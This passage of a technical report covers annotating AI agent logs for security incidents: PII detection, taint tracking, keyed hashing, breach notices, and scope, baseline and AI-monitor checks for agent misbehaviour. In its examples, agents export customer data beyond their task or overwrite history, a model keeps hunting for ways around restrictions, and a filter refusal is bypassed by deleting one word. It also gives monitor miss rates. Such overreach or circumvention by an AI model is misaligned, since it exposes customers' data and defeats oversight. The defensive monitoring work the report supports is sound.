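Retention periods vary widely. GitHub's filter for agent activity covers the last 180 days. Elastic deletes the copies on developers' machines after 30 days and relies on the central system. Sharif's draft recommends twelve months for high-risk systems and six for others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. The paper suggests longer periods for agents whose mistakes would be costly, such as those that make purchases or give financial advice, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

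How long to keep records depends on how long incidents stay undiscovered. A TechRadar article lists three incidents from 2026. One went undetected for 72 days, the affected government heard about another after 84 days, and in the third the developer took roughly four months to confirm the breach. The article warns that the usual 90-day retention period can be too short. Under that period, an organisation that learned of a breach on day 84 would have six days to save its logs, and after four months they would be gone. These are only three cases, chosen to make this point, but they suggest that base records and annotations should be kept for at least six months. A National Law Review article adds that lawyers should reconcile longer retention with privacy duties before an incident occurs.

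Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This category includes AI for hiring and credit scoring but probably not a shop's refund agent. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Sharif's draft attributes this period to Article 12, but the adopted text sets it in Articles 19 and 26, so the draft's legal references need checking. Its August 2026 date for the high-risk duties is also outdated. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 National Law Review article, a law that entered into force that month moved those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act requires systems to record events relevant to identifying risks, but it doesn't require anyone to label those events.

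The main US federal guide to log management, NIST Special Publication 800-92, dates from September 2006, before AI agents. NIST released a draft revision in October 2023 and, according to its *Log Management*, was still working through public comments on that draft. NIST's May workshop may lead to further changes. The workshop's report, Internal Report 8621, appeared in November 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, this could produce updates to 800-92, or companion documents, on model life-cycle events, the origin of data and forensic evidence. Builders have little reason to wait for the current revision for guidance on annotating logs, since it covers planning and explicitly excludes the use of log data.

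## Annotating personal and other sensitive data

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that identifies a person or can be linked to one, such as a name, a phone number or an order history with a customer number. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the broader term personal data, which covers anything that relates to an identifiable person. By that definition, almost every event in a support agent's session contains personal data, because the ticket names a customer. A yes-or-no label would not be useful, because it would mark nearly the whole log.

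A responder needs to know what class of data was detected, since a leaked diagnosis does more harm than a leaked email address, and how many people it concerned. They also need to know whether it appeared in the prompt, the arguments of a tool call, a result or an outgoing message. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for groups of cooperating agents, ran 100 scenarios on each of five models to check tool inputs and logs. Agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62 to 86 per cent of scenarios, but their final answers to the user leaked almost nothing, so scanning only those answers would have missed nearly all of the leaks.

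The last fact is the destination. Sending a home address to the customer who lives there is harmless, but sending it to somebody else is a leak. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats disclosure to the wrong recipient as a separate failure from fetching more data than the task needs. So far, the 4,000-record export in the refund example is only the second kind of failure. Datadog's security staff look for sessions that combine a suspicious prompt with sensitive tool output. Levine and colleagues warn that this combination doesn't prove that data left the company. A responder still has to find the response, network request or later action that sent the data out.

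### How detectors find personal data

The oldest detectors use patterns. A detector for card numbers looks for 16 digits and then applies the Luhn check, which card issuers build into their numbers to catch typing errors. The check doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits contribute 8 + 7 × 2 = 22 and the other eight contribute 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes.

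A random 16-digit number passes the card-number checksum one time in ten, because for any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the total a multiple of 10. A shop that logs 100,000 random 16-digit order numbers would therefore get about 10,000 false matches, or somewhat fewer if the detector also checks the opening digits that card networks use. To reduce these errors, many detectors also look for nearby words such as "card" or "payment". *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector from Cisco that leaves the checksum to a later step, because a mistyped or partly masked card number may still be worth reviewing.

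Names have no checksum, but a named-entity model can recognise them from context. It assigns each word a type such as person or place, so it can pick out the surname in "Ms Keller called again". The model is trained on labelled text and does worse on names unlike those in its training data.

AI-model classifiers can find personal data that patterns miss. A team can prompt a general model to list all personal data in the text, or train a small model for this one job. A general model can recognise that "off sick since May" is health information, but it is slower and sometimes returns output that the logging software can't read.

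A system can also label data by its source, without reading the text. If the shop has marked its customer table as personal, every result from that table inherits the label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes registering each sensitive record before the agent starts, with its owner, category and permitted recipients. Registration gives the class and the number of people directly. It is also the best method for confidential business data, because an unpublished revenue forecast looks like any other number.

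Inherited labels fail if they are too coarse. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) compared a rule-based labeller with the judgements of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 394 events. The labeller gave every tool argument the same label, and agreed with the model no better than chance. A source label should therefore be attached to a column or a record rather than to a whole tool, since one tool may return both opening hours and medical notes.

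### Measured accuracy

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compares three tools for detecting personal data in text: spaCy, a named-entity model; Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft that combines patterns with spaCy; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small general AI model instructed with a prompt. Zafar and Nowaczyk filled templates with invented personal data to produce 100 tidy texts with 350 items to find, and 560 messy texts with 2,330 items. The messy texts had typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. They counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the true item and had the right type, and they tested each tool only on the types it fully supports.

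| Detector | Precision, tidy | Recall, tidy | Precision, messy | Recall, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 67.8% | 85.3% | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Presidio | 75.5% | 89.3% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 78.7% |

Messy text barely affected precision, but recall fell by 11 to 15 percentage points. For a searchable log, losing recall is worse than losing precision. Results also varied widely by data type. Presidio found every US Social Security number in both sets, but its recall for place names fell from 72.5 to 45.7 per cent. Qwen found only 54.3 per cent of the card numbers in messy text, because it mislabelled nearly half of them as Social Security numbers. Fourteen of its 560 answers were unreadable. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend combining detectors, which makes sense when the detectors' mistakes differ this much.

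The test's templates all insert personal data, so the results don't give a false-positive rate for ordinary events in an agent log. The 560 messy texts also came from only 56 templates, and Qwen2.5-3B is far from the best model available. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive items, such as health, religion and criminal offences, recall was 7 per cent for Presidio, 74 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For partial items such as "J. Smith", recall was 2 per cent for Presidio, 78 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 84 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

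Presidio's results vary widely between tests. On maths tutoring transcripts, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports 75 per cent recall but 25 per cent precision, because the tool flagged ordinary numbers as identifiers. On *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several public datasets and requires an exact match, precision was 15 per cent and recall 13 per cent. Agent logs are full of timestamps, row counts and request numbers, so they may well resemble the tutoring transcripts more than tidy prose. A team should measure Presidio on a few hundred of its own events, labelled by hand.

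Whoever annotates the logs should write down what counts as personal data before measuring anything. Hsu and Berlin scored the same detector outputs against two sets of labels for the same texts. Recall for Social Security numbers was 92 per cent under their own labels and 24 per cent under the dataset's original ones. The original labels count "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although nothing in it mentions a passport. Two AI models that reviewed a sample of such disagreements agreed with Hsu and Berlin's labels about 70 per cent of the time, so the original labels were not always wrong.

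Their study is more useful on false positives. They set each detector to wrongly flag a given category in at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At Elastic's volume of about 213,000 events a day, that would mean up to 213 false labels per category per day, or about 2,600 across the detector's twelve categories. This assumes that tool calls resemble chatbot conversations, which may not be true.

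### When the data moves on

All these measurements concern a single piece of text, but personal data moves through a session. Suppose that at step 3 an agent reads a customer record with the note "sick leave since 3 May, at home all day". At step 9 it writes to the courier, "She is still recovering, so any morning works." The message contains no name, number or date, so pattern matching finds nothing. But the courier has the customer's address and now knows something about her health.

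Information-flow tracking deals with this by labeling data where it enters and carrying the label along. The simplest rule labels everything after the first exposure. In FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a model's response takes on the labels of every message in its context, since the model could have used any of them. This rule doesn't depend on wording, so it would catch the courier message at step 9.

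The drawback is that the rule produces many false marks. In a session of 40 events with the first exposure at step 3, it marks all 37 later events. If only four of them carry the data, precision is 11 per cent. In a support session, the first exposure is usually the ticket, so the rule marks nearly every event.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, tried to remove the surplus labels. In recorded model calls from open-source programs, they found that 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Their tool examines the model's attention, the weights with which it draws on earlier text, and drops the label of an input that probably didn't affect the output. When they set it to miss about 1 per cent of the real flows, it removed 44 to 66 per cent of the surplus labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half.

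A miss rate of 1 per cent per call can add up. If data passes through six calls in a row, each receiving only the previous output, the label has about a 6 per cent chance of being lost (1 − 0.99⁶), assuming the misses are independent. The method also needs access to a model's internals, although the experiments suggest that an open model can stand in for a closed one.

The alternative is to track individual values. *Kairos* (2026), a security monitor for agents, keeps a record of what the agent has read and searches each outgoing action for those values, so it would find a private key inside a web address. This method catches copied values but not the courier message. *Kairos* describes tracking values through a language model as an open problem.

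Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, attack part of that problem with NeuroTaint, which examines a session after it has ended. For each action that could do harm, such as sending an email, it works back to the sources that might have influenced it:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it had inserted into the source text.
2. If the marker is absent, it looks for text that the source and the action share.
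3. It then compares their meaning, using lists of numbers that represent the content of each text.
4. For long sources, it repeats this comparison piece by piece.
5. If it still finds nothing, it asks an AI model whether the agent would have taken the same action with a neutral text in place of the source.

On 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow, NeuroTaint reached a precision of 92.1 per cent and a recall of 93.5 per cent. FIDES scored 50.5 and 54.0 per cent in the same test. Its low precision is expected because it treats the existence of a path from source to action as strong evidence of a flow. Its low recall is surprising because such a rule should miss very little. Of its 92 misses, 40 came from four agent frameworks on which it flagged nothing, which looks more like a poor fit with those frameworks than a flaw in the rule. Others involved data that the agent stored in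 one session and used in another, after the labels had disappeared. Broad marking therefore misses little only if the labels survive everywhere the agent can store data.

These figures warrant some caution because the same researchers built both the benchmark and the tool that scored best on it. The researchers also tracked text that an attacker might control, rather than personal data. Half a sentence about someone's health may be harder to track than an attacker's instruction that contains an email address.

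For most logs it makes sense to use both methods. The harness can attach a mark such as "may contain data from event 3" to every later event, which takes little compute. When someone investigates, the more compute-intensive comparison has to run only on the marked events that sent something out, perhaps five of the 37.

### How much content to keep

The comparison at step 9 works only if somebody kept the courier message and the customer record. Investigators want such data kept, as the EchoLeak case in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* showed. Cloud guidance tends to favour removing it. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* says that redaction is reliable only when the log is written, since personal data in a log makes every later access a data-protection concern. The GDPR doesn't forbid detailed security logs, but it requires organisations to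 collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary.

Several compromises keep part of the content:

| What the log keeps | What a responder can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and redacted text | Search by class and read the rest | Items the detector missed stay readable |
| Encrypted original in a separate store | Read everything after approval | Whoever controls the keys can read it too |
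| Plain hash of each value | Check for a known value, link events that share it | Short values are easy to guess |
| Hash with a secret key | The same, if the responder has the key | Offers no more protection than a plain hash once the key leaks |

Redaction can destroy evidence and still reveal who the data is about. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic workflows with deliberate faults. In one case, the workflow should have delivered 64 records of customer A but delivered 16 records of customer B. To find such a fault, a diagnostic program must compare the requested customer with the owner of the records. Pattern-based redaction prevented that comparison, and the program found none of the 60 faults that involved the wrong customer's data. Yet customer A's email address survived in encoded form in a notification. A simple matching program could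 still identify the requested customer in 225 of the 240 runs.

Two other ways of preparing the records worked much better. In the first, the exporting software stated the result of the comparison, for example that none of the records belonged to the requested customer. Such a statement is in effect a security annotation. In the second, the software replaced each identifier with a code that stayed the same throughout a run. With either method, the diagnostic program corrected every fault and the matching program identified nobody. A second, independently written diagnostic program succeeded in 39 of 42 faulty runs with the stated comparisons and in all 42 with the codes. An annotation can replace content only for questions that its designer foresaw, but consistent codes can also help answer new questions.

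Even a log without names can reveal identities. Someone who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the requested customer in 97 of the 240 runs, under all 15 methods tested. Removing row counts from the log prevented this, but responders need those counts to estimate the size of a breach. The annotations themselves therefore need access restrictions.

Encryption preserves the original content for the rare case that needs it. The harness runs the detectors, then encrypts the original before it goes into the separate content store. A responder needs a second person's approval to read the original, and the store records each access. If every session has its own key, deleting that key makes all copies of the session unreadable, including backups. Encryption is probably the best choice for agents that handle customer data, but somebody has to manage the keys carefully because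 losing them makes the evidence unreadable.

### Why a plain hash is not enough

Some recorders store hashes instead of values. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source recorder that hashes tool-call arguments and adds a summary, using pattern matching to remove common secrets and personal data from it. A hash protects a long document well because nobody can guess the whole text, but a nine-digit identifier, such as a US Social Security number, has at most a billion possible values, so an attacker could hash each one until it matches.

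An attacker who obtains the log can therefore compute the hash of 000000000, then of 000000001, and so on, and look up each result in the log. At ten million hashes a second, the whole list takes 100 seconds, and specialised hardware is far faster. A single pass reveals every identifier in the log without reversing the hash function. Salting, which adds a different random value to each record before hashing, only slows this down. The log has to store that value next to the hash, so the attacker can still search a billion candidates for each record.

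A keyed hash, usually HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), depends on both the identifier and a secret key that the log doesn't contain. An attacker without the key can't test candidate identifiers, and guessing a random 256-bit key is infeasible. A responder with access to the key can still compute the hashes of a list of leaked identifiers and find every event in which they appear.

When a log replaces personal values with codes computed with a key, equal values produce equal codes, so anyone who reads the log can tell that two events concern the same person. Using a new key for each session prevents readers from linking events across sessions, but it also prevents responders from counting the distinct people affected across sessions. If sessions instead share a key held by a service that computes codes on request and records each request, responders can count those people without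 having the key. Under the GDPR, the codes remain personal data for an organisation that can link them back to people.

### From the label to a breach notice

For the refund ticket, a fuller version of the "personal data present" annotation might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "event_id": "ev-7731",
  "label": "personal data present",
  "classes": ["name", "email", "postal address"],
  "people": 3720,
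  "people_counted_by": "distinct customer_id",
  "people_ref": "people/ev-7731 (keyed hashes)",
  "place": "tool result",
  "destination": ["support-agent-7", "model provider"],
  "source_label": "customer_db/customers: personal"
}
```

The export returned 4,000 records about 3,720 people, because some customers had more than one record. The model provider is a destination because the harness sends tool results to the model. If another company runs the model, the data left the shop's systems when the harness sent it, presumably under a contract that allows this.

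Suppose the agent later emailed a file with 310 of the records to an outside address, and the keyed hashes for that event match 295 people in the export. If the shop finds no other outgoing event with customer data, 295 is its best estimate of how many people the leak affected. If the log has gaps, 295 is only the minimum, because the shop can't rule out that the data of all 3,720 people leaked. The hashes also prevent double counting. If a second file covered 200 people, 150 of them already in the first, the total would be 345 rather than 495.

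Free text makes the estimate less certain. If a detector with 78 per cent recall finds 780 people in a batch of emails, the true number is around 1,000, provided that its misses are random. That is good enough for a first report, but the team can't write to the 220 or so people the detector missed until it identifies them by running a better detector over the original emails or reading them.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must notify the data-protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice should include, where possible, the categories and approximate numbers of the people and records concerned. The organisation must also tell the affected people without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, though generally not if encryption made the data unreadable to whoever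 obtained it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notices to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so teams should check which version applies.

Whether the risk is high depends heavily on the class of data, and people disagree about how to rank the classes. When two annotators checked the sensitivity levels in the benchmark of Vats and colleagues, their raw agreement was 90.5 per cent, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The log should therefore record a concrete class such as "health" and leave the ranking to the people who handle the breach.

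If the shop's responder confirms the leak at 17:00 on Monday 5 October, the shop should notify the authority by 17:00 on Thursday. It could report that the breach affected between 295 and 3,720 customers and exposed names, email addresses and postal addresses. The GDPR allows the shop to supply further details in stages, so it can narrow the range as it checks the remaining outgoing events.

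## Annotating departures from expected behaviour

The label "outside the task" on the refund agent's export depends on an expectation of what the agent would do. That expectation can come from a written list of what the agent may do for this task, statistics about its past actions, or an AI model that reads the task and the actions. Security teams used the first two long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls them policy detection, in which somebody decides in advance what is undesirable, and anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a user or machine as suspect. An annotation should record which kind of expectation it rests on, because each kind produces different errors.

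### A declared scope

A declared scope lists the tools, resources and limits for one task. For the refund ticket it might look like this:

```json
{
  "task": "ticket-48213",
  "tools": ["ticket.read", "order.lookup", "refund.issue", "ticket.reply"],
  "resources": ["orders of customer 20417"],
  "limits": {"refunds": 1, "refund_total_eur": 80, "records_per_call": 20}
}
```

The export breaks this scope because the tool isn't on the list, the table covers other customers, and 4,000 records is far more than 20. A simple rule can check this in milliseconds, starting on the agent's first day, and the annotation can cite the exact part of the scope that the agent violated. But the rule can't detect misuse inside the scope. For example, if the agent refunds €80 for an order that arrived undamaged, the refund passes every check.

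Somebody also has to write the scope. A shop can use one template for all refund tickets and let the ticketing system fill in the customer number, but nobody can write a tight template for "find out why sales fell in March". *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) criticises existing systems on these grounds. One needs a separate hand-checked policy for each agent. Another derives a fixed plan from the user's request and reportedly completed none of the open-ended tasks in one benchmark. Those systems block actions, so a scope that is too narrow stops the work. In a log it only produces false labels, but a label that appears on half of all tickets is of little use.

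An organisation can also declare one scope for all tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this for its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent's trusted area contains only the code repository it is working in, and users add their own domains and storage. More than twenty rules list what to block, such as disabling logs or changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. Applying these rules often requires facts that the tool call doesn't contain. For example, sending code to a repository may be routine or a leak, depending on whether outsiders can read that repository. Anthropic's software now checks this first, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

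### A statistical baseline

A baseline needs history instead of a list. The simplest kind counts which call follows which. Suppose the support agent has looked up 8,000 orders, and the log shows what it did next each time:

| Call after an order lookup | Times | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | 4,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| Reply to the customer | 2,000 | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
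| Look up another order | 1,996 | about 1 in 4 | about 2 bits |
| Export customers | 4 | 1 in 2,000 | about 11 bits |

The last column follows the usual definition of surprisal, which *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives as the negative logarithm of an event's probability. With a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit:

surprisal = −log₂ *P*(this call | previous call).

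A reply has a surprisal of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, and an export has −log₂(1/2,000) ≈ 11 bits. Each extra bit means the call is half as likely. If one call in 2,000 is as rare as the export, Elastic's 213,000 events a day would include about 107 such calls, few enough to label but too many to investigate one by one.

The surprisals of the calls in a session add up because their probabilities multiply. A long session therefore has a high total even if nothing odd happened in it, while an average hides single unusual events. Adding one 11-bit call to 39 calls of 1.5 bits raises the average only from 1.5 to about 1.7 bits. It is better to record both the highest surprisal and the average for each session.

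A baseline can mark actions that nobody thought to forbid. This one considers only the order of the calls, so an export of ten records gets the same 11 bits as an export of 4,000. The shop could add a second baseline for the number of records, or use a language model to estimate probabilities from much more context. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) takes the language-model approach to the results that tools return. It calculates the surprisal of each result twice, once given only the tool's specification and once given the whole session so far. Some anomalies show up only in the second calculation. For instance, an order total of €4,000 is valid under the specification but odd if the customer wrote about a €40 order.

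Research on baselines for agents is at an early stage. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reduces an agent's actions to four types and counts which type follows which, as in the table above. Its preliminary test of anomaly detection covers only 347 sessions, too few to learn much about events that happen once in 2,000.

### When the history misleads

A new agent has no history. A common way to handle calls that have never occurred is to add one to every count, so that no probability is zero. If the agent has 20 tools, every call starts with a probability of 1 in 20, or 4.3 bits, so an export of the customer table looks as normal as a reply. After 100 order lookups, a call that has never followed one gets 1 in 120, or 6.9 bits. Such a call reaches 11 bits only after 2,028 lookups. Until then, the shop can use the counts of an older agent with the same job and tools. If there is no such agent,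 the log should contain a "no baseline yet" record, so that a responder doesn't assume that unlabelled calls are normal.

A new model version can cause the opposite problem. If the new model checks each order twice before it issues a refund, thousands of harmless sessions will look unusual. The shop should keep separate counts for each model and harness version, and can run the new model on old tasks in a test system to get initial counts. However, somebody should read the largest differences before accepting them as normal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models would stop when a restriction blocked them, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept looking for a way around it. Software that relearned its baseline every night would soon have treated searching for workarounds as normal.

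The worst case is a baseline learned from activity that was already improper. Suppose the support agents have used the customer export as a shortcut for a year, so that it now follows 500 of 8,500 lookups. Its surprisal is then only about 4 bits, and no reasonable threshold would catch it. With some methods, later data cannot correct the mistake. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from normal sessions which tools may follow which, and new sessions can add relations but never remove one. An improper sequence in the training sessions therefore remains acceptable until somebody rebuilds the baseline. An easy precaution is to have a person who knows the job compare the fifty most common transitions with the declared scope.

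### An AI model's judgement

An AI model that reads the task can judge actions that nobody listed and that have no history. It needs the task as the agent received it and the agent's actions. In one well-documented example, Claude Code uses a model to decide whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. File reads and edits inside the project skip this check. For most other actions, the model first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same material and reasons before it decides.

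Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate of the full check could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. A log can store both the quick answer, which is better for searches because misses do the most damage there, and the reasoned answer, which is better for alerts.

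In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

Anthropic gives the model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the model to approve an action, and the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Including both made the results on overreaching actions worse. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the model then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the tool results, however, the model can't check where a value came from. If a user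 writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the agent may have looked up the job ID or made it up. A detector that runs after the action can check this by searching the recorded tool results for the ID.

Human approval may be a poor standard for measuring such a model. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the model blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were clicking through prompts in an artificial project, so the study is a poor guide to how a responder would judge a single event they sat down to examine. It does suggest that "approved by user" in a log is weak evidence that an action was proper.

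### Steps that are wrong only together

Suppose an agent that prepares sales documents reads 60 customer contracts, compresses them into one archive and uploads the archive to a file-sharing service. Its scope allows all three actions, because the agent also reads contracts to summarise them, compresses old drafts to save space and uploads brochures for customers. The baseline doesn't help detect the problem either. If a compression follows one file read in 16, and an upload follows every second compression, the surprisals are 4 bits and 1 bit. The baseline compares each call only with the one before, so the upload's surprisal doesn't reflect the contract reads.

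A sequence rule can detect an agent compressing confidential files and then uploading the archive. The rule labels an upload if the archive contains files marked confidential, so the harness must record which files went into it. A rule that checked only the last ten events would miss the connection if the agent did enough other work between the compression and the upload. Sequeira and colleagues give a shorter example, in which an email agent forwards a message and then deletes it. The user may have wanted a tidy inbox, but an attacker who had hijacked the agent would also delete the message to hide the forwarding.

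Nobody can write a sequence rule for every combination of steps, so an AI model may have to read the whole session. OpenAI concluded from its long-running agents that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It added a monitor that reviews each session as it runs and can pause it. In replays of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no rates.

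Splitting the work between agents makes such a sequence harder to find. If the sales agent tells a second agent to compress and upload a folder, that instruction takes the place of a user's request, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when one agent hands work to another, and reviews the second agent's full history when it reports back.

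### Labels on sessions

None of the sales agent's events deserves a label of its own, so the annotation has to apply to the session:

```json
{
  "annotation_id": "an-81350",
  "applies_to": {"sessions": ["s-3107"], "up_to_event": "ev-9264"},
  "label": "confidential files uploaded in an archive",
  "severity": "high",
  "confidence": 0.8,
  "detector": "archive-upload-rule 1.1",
  "judged_at": "2026-10-06T10:41:07Z",
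  "evidence": ["ev-9112 to ev-9171", "ev-9240", "ev-9264"]
}
```

The evidence field lists the reads, the compression and the upload, so a responder doesn't have to search several hundred events for the reason. The field `up_to_event` shows how much of the session the detector had examined, since the agent may have continued afterwards. The list of sessions can include that of a second agent that took over part of the work. *TrajAD* (2026) treats finding the faulty step as a separate task from deciding whether a session contains one. A log should also record these two judgements separately, because a detector may correctly detect a problem but point to the wrong event.

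Session labels can also summarise event labels, but labelling a session whenever any of its events has a label would mislabel many long, harmless sessions. If a detector wrongly labels 1 per cent of harmless events, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless session of 200 events has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false label (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). At Anthropic's rate of 0.4 per cent, the chance is 55 per cent. Longer sessions need a stricter rule, such as requiring a minimum number of labels or at least one severe label.

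### Cheap rules before an expensive judge

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) test a way to avoid paying for an AI model to judge every action. Simple rules check each action before it runs. Single-event rules check its type and search its arguments for text patterns. Sequence rules also check earlier records, for example to detect an outgoing transfer after sensitive data has entered the session. If a rule matches, an AI model receives the task, the most recent records and a description of the rule, and returns a verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" with an explanation that cites records. One "malicious" or three "suspicious" verdicts flag the whole session.

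Another AI model writes the rules. It starts with one rule that sends every action that changes something or sends something out to the auditor. In each round it sees harmful sessions that the system missed and harmless ones that it flagged, and proposes new rules and new instructions for the auditor. Zhang and colleagues keep a proposal only if it increases

*J* = TPR − FPR − λ · *C*/*C*₀.

TPR, the true-positive rate, is recall measured on sessions, and FPR is the false-positive rate. *C* is the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) that auditing uses per session, *C*₀ is that average for the starting rule, and λ = 0.1 is the weight given to token use. On the tuning sessions, five rounds raised the TPR from 47.5 to 95 per cent and the FPR from 5 to 7.5 per cent, while average token use fell from 34,300 to 15,700. *J* therefore rose from 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1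 = 0.325 to 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.829. Because λ is so small, doubling the starting token use would still raise *J* if the TPR rose by slightly more than ten percentage points and the FPR stayed the same.

The sessions come from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs of four older models and used only those on which the benchmark's two checks agreed. The final test had 81 unsafe and 68 safe sessions, on tasks that played no part in the tuning:

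| Method | Unsafe sessions flagged | Safe sessions flagged | Audits per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69 per cent fewer tokens than the full audit and halved the false alarms, but it missed more unsafe sessions. The full audit flagged ten that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the gate let the decisive action pass unexamined. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the benchmark records by element number, so no rule could identify the button. A log builder can avoid this by recording the button's text. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but gave verdicts too mild to flag the session.

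The false-alarm rate of 5.9 per cent is uncertain because it represents only four of 68 sessions. On a separate validation set of 33 safe sessions, the rate was 24.2 per cent. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety filter refused some requests, mostly because the session contained harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections rest on refusals alone. Without those 14, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6 per cent. In one case the filter blocked a task that asked for "silently" taken screenshots, but allowed it once that word was removed. An annotated log should record a refusal as a separate result, since a responder may want to send those sessions to a different model or a person.

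Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on groups of agents, with ten attack runs and ten harmless runs for each. The gated system caught every attack without a false alarm and used 82 and 86 per cent fewer tokens than a full audit. But most of the savings came from the harmless runs, which apparently contained no legitimate sensitive work and almost never matched the gate. A real support agent does such work all day, so a shop would probably save less.

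### Results from balanced tests

More than half of the sessions in that test were unsafe, a much higher share than in working systems. If 2 per cent of sessions were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 20 per cent of the tuned system's flags would be correct, against 12 per cent for the full audit. Other evaluations also do not measure how many labels would be correct when attacks are rare. Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on invented healthcare and procurement tasks, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours in each. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.93 and 0.96. Agent-Sentry, which combines a classifier trained on past sessions, a list of trusted values and an AI model for unclear cases, blocked 94.3 per cent of successful prompt injections and allowed 95.1 per cent of harmless runs.

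Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of these detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, and AgentDojo, a set of recorded ones. One detector scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 88 per cent of the time, but at an attack rate of 2 per cent it produced twelve false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6 per cent. Precision was 11.7 per cent when the harmless sessions were all ordinary ones, and 3.9 per cent when they were all the benchmark's "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easily mistaken for attacks.

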